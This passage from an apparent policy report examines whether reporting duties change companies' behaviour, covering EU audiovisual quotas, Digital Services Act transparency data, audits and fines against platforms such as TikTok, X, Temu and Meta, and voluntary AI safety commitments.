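The British regulator Ofcom learned more by demanding specific information under UK rules derived from the directive, though some of what it received was wrong. In 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls. In 2025 it fined the operator of OnlyFans £1.05 million for misstating the age threshold in its facial age checks. Both companies had reported their own errors to Ofcom, so the cases do not show that Ofcom could have detected them. Both cases also concern answers to specific requests, which are easier to prove false than a general statement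 that a platform protects children.

### The proposed database and the 2026 evaluation

National regulators have proposed changing the source of the figures on European works. *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (European Media Board, 30 July 2026) supports centralising the data in the database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body in Strasbourg. It also describes the current quotas as having "proven effectiveness", but the independent figures make that hard to accept, at least for television.

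A central database would apply one method to every country and could include the large services that national reports often leave out. The Observatory has already produced its own estimate for on-demand catalogues, 32% in September 2022, which is much closer to the researchers' count than to the governments'. The database would still need data on where each programme was made and a way to handle the different quotas that countries set for their own languages or for independent producers.

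The Commission has to evaluate the whole directive by 19 December 2026 but had not published the evaluation by early December. Its call for evidence, *Audiovisual Media Services Directive*, lists the promotion of European works among the subjects to examine and mentions cutting unnecessary regulatory burden, but it does not discuss the reporting duties. The Commission had planned to carry out the evaluation together with the impact assessment for a new law. Satellifacts reported that this law has been postponed to 2027, which may delay the evaluation as well.

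If the Observatory supplied the shares, governments could stop compiling them and report only why a service missed its quota and what the regulator did about it. A database cannot contain this information, and the Commission has asked for it in successive reports.

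## Platform moderation: checking companies' reports against their own data

To check governments' figures on European works, researchers had to make their own count from programme guides and streaming catalogues. Checking a platform's moderation figures takes less work, because the Digital Services Act makes platforms report the same decisions twice.

### Totals and single decisions

Besides publishing totals in its transparency report, a platform must write a statement of reasons each time it removes a post, makes one harder to find or suspends an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the platform must use the statement to tell the affected user what the restriction is, what facts it is based on, whether automated tools played a part, which law or platform rule the content broke and how to contest the decision. The platform then sends a copy without personal data to the European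 Commission's public Transparency Database, which has collected these statements since September 2023.

Suppose Plaza, the invented platform, removes 1,000 posts in six months. Its report should give that total, and the database should contain 1,000 statements from Plaza for the same months. If the database contains only 600, either the report or the database is wrong, or they count different things. If both give 1,000, they could still both be wrong, because Plaza wrote them both. The comparison is therefore weaker verification than the re-checks in Gujarat, where engineers measured the pollution again.

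Before the common templates of July 2025, each platform designed its own report, so researchers made such comparisons largely by hand. Very large platforms now all report on the same half-years, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The template divides each report into machine-readable files. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) has eleven, on subjects including notices, actions on the platform's own initiative, appeals, automated tools, moderation staff and user numbers. The database now uses the same content categories as the reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to find mismatches at scale.

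### What earlier checks found

The first studies of the database found that platforms filled in the compulsory fields but gave little useful information. Kaushal and colleagues' *Automated Transparency* (2024) criticised statements that cited a platform's terms of service without identifying the rule the user had broken. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that platforms left out many optional details and that their statements conflicted with their own transparency reports. For example, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

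In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) compared the number of accounts Instagram reported terminating with the number in the database. Instagram's third report gave 17.99 million, while the database had 12.56 million. For the next period, the report gave 18.46 million and the database had more, at 23.72 million. Sekwenz and colleagues blame poor data integration and inconsistent definitions. Late filing to the database may also have contributed, since its shortfall in the first period nearly equals its surplus in the next. But that would not explain a shortfall of 6.3 million in the period before these two.

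Platforms' statements changed little after a year of practice. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's first 100 days with 100 days ending in October 2024. Platforms can justify a decision by saying that the content falls outside the "scope of platform service", a vague category that can cover anything from nudity to age limits. On average, the eight largest social media platforms used it for 42.68% of their statements in the first period and 41.04% in the second. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

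### Five tests of the first common reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, made the first systematic check of the new reports. They collected all 630 million statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed in the second half of 2025, along with the platforms' reports for the same months. They tested each platform's user numbers, how promptly it filed statements, what it disclosed about automation, and how many actions it took on its own initiative and in response to notices.

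User numbers determine which platforms have the extra duties. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues estimated that there could be at most 28.5 million users, even including businesses and foreign tourists. YouTube counts accounts, so a person with three accounts counts as three users, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports.

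Platforms must send their statements to the database "without undue delay". Snapchat and LinkedIn typically did so on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and on 36 days it filed nothing. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

The figures on automation were hard to believe. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but still had no fully automated decisions in the database. Almost all of X's statements were about synthetic media, such as deepfakes. X claimed that people had found and dealt with nearly all of this media on the day it appeared, without automated tools.

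In the new reports, companies must also state how well their automated systems perform. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. Recall is normally the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. Both figures can be correct. If 1,000 of 100,000 videos break the rules, and a system catches two of them and wrongly flags none, its recall is only 0.2%, but it has classified 99,002 videos correctly, an accuracy of 99%. Still, it seems likelier that YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way than that its system was almost useless for user content.

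The last two tests compared the number of actions in the companies' reports with the number in their own data. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules, and actions that followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organisation.

| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | After a notice: database | After a notice: report |
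|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
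| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Trujillo and colleagues express the size of each gap as "log-odds". Their values match the natural logarithm of the report's count divided by the database's count, so zero means that the two agree. For YouTube's own-initiative actions the value is +5.186, and

e^5.186 ≈ 179

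so YouTube's report contains about 179 times as many of these actions as the database. (The rounded counts in the table give 176.) For TikTok, +0.425 means about one and a half times as many. Snapchat's value for notices is −6.385, which means that the database has about 593 times as many actions as the report.

Mislabelling within the database can explain only a small part of the largest gaps. YouTube filed about 2.9 million statements, excluding those about its own-initiative actions on advertisements. Even if all of these were really about own-initiative actions on user content, they would make up only about a tenth of the number in YouTube's report. Snapchat filed 2.45 million statements of all kinds but reported 19.79 million own-initiative actions.

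Finally, Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's database records and reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), giving completeness the most weight because nobody can reconstruct missing information afterwards. X received 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its reports, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score. The scores are partly a matter of judgement, and some are generous. YouTube, for instance, received 4 for the consistency of its database records despite the 179-fold gap.

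### Why the accounts differ

Snapchat's gap in notices probably comes from a change in how it counts them. Before the templates, it reported about 760,000 notices of illegal content a month, including those sent through the app's ordinary reporting button. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, it now counts only notices sent through a special form for the Digital Services Act, about 1,000 a month. The database apparently still includes actions that followed the other notices.

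The new rule also distorts the trend. Snapchat's reported notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from over 50,000 a month to about 100. Someone who compared the two reports without reading the method could conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

The law accounts for some differences. Platforms do not have to write a statement of reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (essentially spam), but their reports still cover those actions. This may explain part of the gap at LinkedIn, where 93% of own-initiative decisions concern illegal products, fraud and fake accounts, according to the Danish study. It is a poor explanation for the gap at YouTube, where 92% concern the protection of minors or violent, hateful and disturbing content.

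Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X produce the reports and the database records. If so, the mismatch may come from poor coordination rather than an attempt to hide anything. X is unlikely to have been concealing the 20.87 million actions, since it published the total in its report. But the quality of that report also shows that X can compile detailed figures, which makes it harder to excuse the poor database records as a technical problem.

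Unclear instructions also contributed. Google complained in YouTube's report that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users. Platforms also disagree about when a decision counts as fully automated. The template asks for the accuracy of automated tools in each EU language, but Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content and gave figures by country instead. Some companies have corrected their reports. Meta raised its number of Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 from 6 to 25 in an updated version. After about five weeks, Snap replaced its first harmonised report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

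Other faults are harder to excuse. On a single day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which it reported moderating content before anyone had published it. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them. Tessa and colleagues see a more general problem in the law's design, which lets platforms control the classifications and explanations that outsiders use to understand their moderation.

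Facebook's form for reporting illegal content offers users only five categories, one of which is "other", so Facebook counts notices about hate speech as "other" even when the user has named the relevant law. Facebook's report can therefore be accurate without showing how many people complained about hate speech.

The templates fixed several problems. In 2024, the Danish centre had found the reports so fragmented that they were difficult to compare. All very large platforms now report on the same months and use a common list of 17 main categories and 67 subcategories, and moderators count towards a language only if they speak it at an upper-intermediate level or better. But platforms can still add their own categories, and in the first harmonised reports they classed about 240 million decisions as "other", including 91% of Snapchat's own-initiative decisions and 70% of Facebook's. The templates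 also do not require platforms to report how much content users post in total, so nobody can calculate what share they moderate.

Comparing the two public accounts can reveal such faults, but a regulator or researcher would need the platform's internal records to determine which account is right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes extending the checks to those records.

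### Whether moderation itself changed

The cross-checks test whether platforms report accurately and completely, but they don't measure whether platforms moderate better. Removal totals also leave out how many people saw a post before it was removed. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that platforms had failed to reduce exposure to illegal content.

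Tessa and colleagues came closer to testing moderation itself by examining how platforms reacted to the European Parliament elections of June 2024. In their systemic risk assessments, platforms claimed to have taken special measures, such as more monitoring or dedicated teams. If these measures changed everyday moderation, the database should contain more decisions, or faster ones, around the vote. Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions.

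They also examined unusual peaks and found one clearly connected to the elections. In September, LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after users posted them. For most other peaks, the statements were too vague to show the cause.

The platforms may have acted even though the database shows no change. A platform might have made political posts less prominent in its recommendations or stopped fake accounts from registering, and neither would necessarily produce more statements. A surge in removals would not have shown that the reporting duty works either, because all eight platforms had to report throughout these months. The study could therefore detect a response to an election but not to reporting.

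Some of the platforms' own figures suggest that moderation practice has changed a great deal, though not always towards more moderation. Instagram reported removing 76.3 million pieces of content in its first report and 6.8 million in its fourth. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the reports did not explain this 91% drop. The older reports covered periods of different lengths, but that can't account for such a large drop. The Danish centre also cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. The reporting duty helped make this reduction visible but did not prevent it. Whether users are worse off depends on how many of the earlier removals were mistakes.

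Moderator numbers both rose and fell among companies under the same duty. Between 2023 and late 2025, the number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 to 11 at TikTok and rose from 15 to 56 at Snapchat. Meta reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in its previous report, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. These figures do not measure how much content each moderator handles, and Meta has planned to replace some moderators with AI.

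Platforms have clearly changed their behaviour in one respect, by reversing many of their moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in the law's first two years and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. But these reversals result from users' right to complain, and the platforms' reports only count them.

Better evidence on moderation comes from outsiders who notify platforms of illegal content and record what happens. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) compares removal rates from the monitoring exercise for the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. Platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content in 2025, compared with about 64% in 2022, before the Digital Services Act applied to them. These rates show no sign of improvement, but there is no comparison group, and the mix of reported posts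 may have changed. The German organisation HateAid tested major platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and found that many of the posts it reported stayed online, but it had no measurements from before the law.

Such tests can also cast doubt on a platform's report. Instagram reported a median of 10.7 hours to act on notices from trusted flaggers. Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children and a trusted flagger, waited an average of 10 days for Instagram's response, and 74 days in one case. Both figures could be correct, because a few very long delays raise an average without moving the median, and Instagram may count a notice as dealt with at an earlier point than Red Barnet does. In 2025 Red Barnet sent Instagram 28 cases, and Instagram removed the illegal content in 46% of them.

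Most platforms published their second round of harmonised reports in August 2026, but nobody appears to have published a similar cross-check of that round or a study of whether the templates changed moderation. Researchers can now at least compare two periods under the same rules. To measure the effect of reporting itself, testers could send similar notices to web hosts just above and just below the size at which the duty begins.

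## Platform risk reports, audits and fines: the enforcement record

Researchers can compare a platform's moderation totals with its database records, but they have no second source for its yearly systemic risk assessment. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors and the European Commission check these assessments, so most evidence about their effect comes from audit opinions and enforcement cases.

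### The yearly cycle

A very large platform must look for risks in the design of its service and in the way people use it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists risks that include illegal content and harm to elections, human rights, public health and children. The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

The platform chooses and pays an independent auditor, who gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on each of the platform's duties. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the platform must explain in writing how it will carry them out, or why it will not. It must publish the assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information first.

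Platforms completed their first assessments in 2023 but did not publish them until November 2024. By then they had finished their second assessments, so outside readers could not influence them.

The European Commission had placed 25 services under these duties by November 2025, according to its *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026.

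### What readers found

In October 2025, 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators met for a workshop on the documents published under the Act. In Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), Stefania di Stefano and Suzanne Vergnolle report that platforms focused on the formalities of reporting and neglected its substance. The documents were hard to find, covered different periods and framed the same issues differently. They did not explain in detail how platforms had assessed their risks or whether their countermeasures worked. Some were self-congratulatory, which suggested box-ticking. One team built an archive of the risk reports because companies might quietly amend them after publication.

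Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this kind of ceremony where outsiders cannot easily judge quality. However, the workshop participants reached a collective judgement rather than scoring the reports systematically, and they may have seen less than the regulators, who receive the confidential parts. They also had only documents to go on, so they could not tell whether the platforms had changed their conduct.

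A common template would make the assessments easier to compare, but di Stefano and Vergnolle fear it would encourage generic text. They prefer guidelines on periods and methods, adapted to each type of service, because a marketplace and a social network have different risks.

Companies revise these reports with particular readers in mind, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*. In their 2025 assessments, Meta softened its language on enforcement, Google and YouTube narrowed their references to misinformation, and LinkedIn removed earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity. TikTok, by contrast, disclosed more about hate speech, elections and fact-checking. Digital Watch attributes the American companies' changes to US politics, and TikTok's to its vulnerability to regulators in both the United States and Europe. If this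 is right, pressure from readers affects the reports, but the strongest pressure may not come from the readers EU legislators had in mind.

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, have published a joint report on systemic risks online. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *First report of the Digital Services Committee on monitoring systemic risks online*, the joint report draws on the risk assessments, audits and moderation reports, as well as independent research and evidence from civil society. The recurring risks include harm to users' mental health, dangers to children, generative AI and breaches of intellectual property on marketplaces.

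The joint report also summarises what platforms do about these risks. Some, for example, use automated systems to detect emojis that serve as code for selling drugs. The summary helps regulators compare platforms, but it does not establish that the measures work. To learn whether emoji detection reduces drug sales, someone would have to measure how easily users can still find drugs.

### What auditors found

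Auditors have access that outside readers lack. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports published in late 2025. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has a commercial interest in such audits. Nineteen of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, Stripchat's was fully positive, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

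These results look worse than they are, because a single failure is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. Only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. A social media platform has about 80 such duties. If it had a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all would be

0.94^80 ≈ 0.7%

In practice, failures tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher. The overall opinion is still a poor measure of how well a platform manages its risks.

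The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first year of audits to 6% in the second, although it rose for some duties.

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulative interface design | 26% | 5% |
| Give users a statement of reasons | 26% | 5% |
| Publish moderation figures | 31% | 22% |
| Tell users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
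| Give trusted flaggers' notices priority | 0% | 23% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided | 15% | 43% |

Some of these changes may reflect differences in the audits rather than in the platforms' conduct. Four of the 23 platforms had no audit in the first year, and auditors used different methods. There were also still few trusted flaggers that year, which gave auditors little to test. Wikipedia went from being the only platform without a negative opinion to having the highest share of them, which a change in testing could explain at least as well as a change in conduct.

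The platforms' auditors reported many failures, unlike the auditors in Gujarat's old system, who passed almost every factory. They were much less critical of the risk assessments. Only about 5% of opinions on the basic duty to assess risks were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% reached no conclusion. An auditor can more easily check whether a message went out on time than whether a company has adequately considered risks to elections.

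Auditors also deferred to the Commission. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, for the same reason. Regulators are supposed to learn from the audits, so an audit adds little when the auditor waits for the regulator to decide.

Platforms changed some practices around the time of these audits. Several added contact points or more languages partway through the audit year. Some stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, to avoid breaking the ban on targeting them with personal data. The ban probably explains that change better than the audit does. KPMG found only limited evidence that the platforms' corrections to moderation would last.

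### The disinformation code before and after its recognition under the Act

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary commitment, and the EU later gave it a formal role under the Digital Services Act. This allows a rare comparison of reports on similar subjects before and after the change. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign. In 2020 ERGA, a group of European media regulators, reviewed the companies' reports and found that they were too general and had too little data on individual countries for regulators to verify them.

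A stronger code in 2022 set out 44 commitments and 128 measures, and required very large platforms to report every six months. In early 2023 the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's first report as short of data. Twitter, now X, responded by leaving the code that May, without a penalty, instead of producing a better report.

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the Board endorsed the code under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. Before then, platforms reduced what they had promised. Google, for example, said it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International counted a 31% fall in the number of measures the large platforms had signed up to.

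Dropping commitments can make a platform's compliance look better without any change in its conduct. Suppose Plaza, the invented platform, has signed up to 100 measures and carries out 60 of them. If it drops 31 of the other 40, its compliance rate rises from 60% to 87% (60 of 69), but it does no more against disinformation than before.

The first reports since the change cover July to December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, they include data on the platforms' measures and special sections on elections and the war in Ukraine. Joining the code is still voluntary, but auditors now check signatories' adherence every year, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has done enough about its risks. In its announcement, the Commission did not assess whether the platforms' measures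 were sufficient.

Very large platforms reduced their commitments before the audits and the code's new status began to apply in July 2025. That reduction is the clearest effect of the change so far. It also means that comparing reports from before and after July 2025 cannot isolate the impact of the audits and the new status, even though the reporting interval stayed at six months.

### Germany's fine for an incomplete report

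Fines for poor reports predate the Digital Services Act. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to publish figures every six months on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 pieces of content, while YouTube reported about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000.

Facebook had a hard-to-find form for complaints under the German law and an ordinary reporting button that most people used. Its report largely left out complaints made through the button. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report.

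Facebook's omission was easy to see because rivals had published comparable figures, which supports the case for common measures. Those figures did not show whether Facebook removed illegal posts more slowly than its rivals, and the fine concerned only how it counted complaints. The amount was also not much of a deterrent for a company with revenue of more than $70 billion that year. Snapchat now counts only notices sent through a special form, which suggests that the underlying problem has outlasted the German law.

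### TikTok Lite and the missing assessment

In April 2024 TikTok launched a reward programme in France and Spain through TikTok Lite, a simpler version of its app. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, especially for children.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment that the Act requires before a critical new feature launches. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

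This is one of the clearest changes in practice in the record, and TikTok responded so quickly that there is little doubt about the cause. The missing report also made it easier for the Commission to open proceedings, because it did not have to prove that the programme had harmed anyone, which would have taken far longer than a week.

The case is weaker evidence for reporting at fixed intervals. TikTok had completed its first yearly assessment in 2023 but had evidently not learned from it to assess a new feature before launch. The next yearly assessment would have come months after the programme reached users. The important factors were a report tied to an event and a regulator that asked for it at once.

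### X and the settlements

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, gives three grounds: X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, deceived users and exposed them to scams; its public archive of advertisements lacked transparency and was unreliable; and it obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, the fine was €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers.

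None of these duties requires periodic reports, so the fine is not evidence that such reports changed X's behaviour. But the advertising archive and researchers' access help outsiders check what platforms write about themselves, including their risk assessments, which are hard to test even with this help.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026 but also submitted a plan to comply. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised better search tools and more information in its advertising archive. X also promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically.

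Under X's plan, an external auditor will check the changes. The Board for Digital Services considered this part of the plan inadequate and therefore judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X had to consider. X has six months to carry it out before the audit, so the results will not be available until 2027.

TikTok faced a similar complaint about its advertising archive but avoided a fine by agreeing to binding commitments (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). Several other companies have also changed their services or promised to do so after the Commission intervened, including AliExpress (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*) and Meta (European Commission, *Commission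 accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

| Company | What preceded the change | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A request for information | Stopped advertisers from targeting people by sensitive personal data |
| AliExpress | Formal proceedings | Better risk management, advertising transparency and control of its affiliate programme, under a monitoring trustee |
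| TikTok | Preliminary findings in May 2025 | Complete advertisements in its archive, including links, and faster updates |
| Meta | An investigation | Easier ways to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions |

Of these four, only AliExpress's agreement directly concerns how a company manages its systemic risks. The others concern specific duties that the Commission could enforce even if no platform wrote a risk assessment.

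Lawsuits provide indirect evidence that companies care about some kinds of disclosure, because companies are unlikely to go to court over a disclosure they expect nobody to read. Amazon won a temporary court order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. Several pornography platforms sought similar orders and lost.

### Temu and the price of an empty report

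Deterrence theory implies that a regulator must reject and penalise reports that are too vague to be false. The Commission did so in May 2026, when it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment.

Temu entered the EU market in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users there by October 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. The Commission also found that the assessment failed to examine properly how illegal products could spread through Temu's recommendations or the influencers it pays to promote products.

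Outside evidence exposed these faults. An independent organisation bought products for the Commission and found that a very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of illegal products in the categories they tested. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, had complained about Temu in May 2024 and later found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

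The shoppers chose particular products to test, so the failure rates do not apply to everything on Temu, but they do show that Temu had overlooked a serious problem. Like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, the test purchases checked the conduct itself, so they could reveal a dangerous charger that even a careful rereading of Temu's report would have missed.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the 2024 assessment did not reflect the current state of its systems. In October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the assessment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will analyse the risks specific to its platform and use reliable metrics to test whether its measures reduce them. It will also examine the limits of its moderation and whether its recommendations or sellers' tactics spread illegal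 goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Temu therefore had to remedy its bad report mainly by producing a better one. Whether its customers are safer depends on what it does with the analysis. On 17 November 2026, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's product checks and penalties for sellers were ineffective and its moderation weak (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

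### Four assessments of the same risk

The European Commission's latest case against Meta suggests that a company can report a risk for years without dealing with it, even though repeated reporting is supposed to make problems harder to ignore. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments.

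Millions of these advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess such tactics, failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures.

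Meta can still contest these findings, and an unchanged risk does not prove that it did nothing, because scammers adapt. But the four reports may now hurt Meta's defence, because they help the Commission argue that Meta knew about the problem and had several chances to learn from experience. Defenders of reporting duties expect this delayed effect. The Commission also used complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, public evidence and Meta's answers to its questions.

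### Whether reports or regulators moved the platforms

These cases are considerable evidence that reports do little until a regulator acts. TikTok withdrew its reward programme only after the Commission threatened to suspend it. Temu revised its assessment method after it was fined. Meta's scam problem persisted through four assessments. The evidence of dangerous products came from test purchases and public authorities, not from Temu's report.

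But the reports also gave the Commission a basis for enforcement. The Temu case allows a rough comparison, because the Commission pursued both the company's risk assessment and its measures against those risks. It opened proceedings in October 2024 and reached preliminary findings on the assessment nine months later, but took more than two years from the opening to reach preliminary findings on the measures. The Commission may have dealt with the easier question first, but that would still support the reporting duty, because showing that a company failed to examine a risk can be easier than showing that its countermeasures were inadequate.

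The record best fits a combination of the two views. A report can give a regulator grounds to intervene and evidence of what the company knew, but the regulator needs independent information and enough staff to use it. X's case also shows that the Commission can impose a large fine without relying on a periodic report.

The Commission's capacity is limited. According to KPMG, it had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the Act by January 2026. Fifteen had led to investigations, only three of which had concluded. Most of the requests concerned risk assessment and mitigation. Moderation reports ranked eighth among nine subjects, perhaps because the Commission could already consult the Transparency Database or was waiting for the first common reports. A platform with inaccurate moderation figures therefore had less reason to expect questions than one with a weak risk assessment.

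### Compliance that leaves no case

Enforcement cases are a poor sample of what platforms do, because a company that fixes a problem early gives the Commission no reason to open a case. Suppose ten platforms each discover a serious risk while writing their assessments. Seven fix it and three do not, and the Commission opens cases against two of those three. The enforcement record would then include only two platforms, both of which changed nothing until the regulator acted, and would omit the seven that fixed the risk without intervention.

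It would also be wrong to credit the reporting duty with all seven. If the platforms were already planning the same repairs, the duty had no effect, and the two public cases would look the same either way. The existing cases are also not typical of the rest, because the Commission is more likely to investigate platforms that attract complaints, press attention or political pressure.

Internal documents could help distinguish between these possibilities. An auditor could use them to record when a platform first discovered a risk, who proposed the remedy and whether the company had budgeted for that remedy before the assessment began. If auditors did this for a random selection of risks at every platform, they would also find risks that platforms fixed without an enforcement case.

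## Voluntary AI commitments: scoring what companies publish

When AI companies began making safety promises to governments in 2023, outsiders had no power to request their internal documents, unlike auditors of very large platforms. Researchers and campaign groups have therefore had to judge the promises mainly by what the companies publish, usually by scoring it.

### What companies promised to report

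In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern conduct, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. For example, the companies promised to have testers probe their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

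Only the sixth commitment is a promise to report publicly. The reports cover a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and risks to society. They are due when a company releases a significant new model, rather than at regular intervals.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company had to set out in its framework the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would stay below that point. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

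The G7's Hiroshima process comes closest to a periodic reporting duty. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes their answers without auditing them and invites yearly updates. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

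### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

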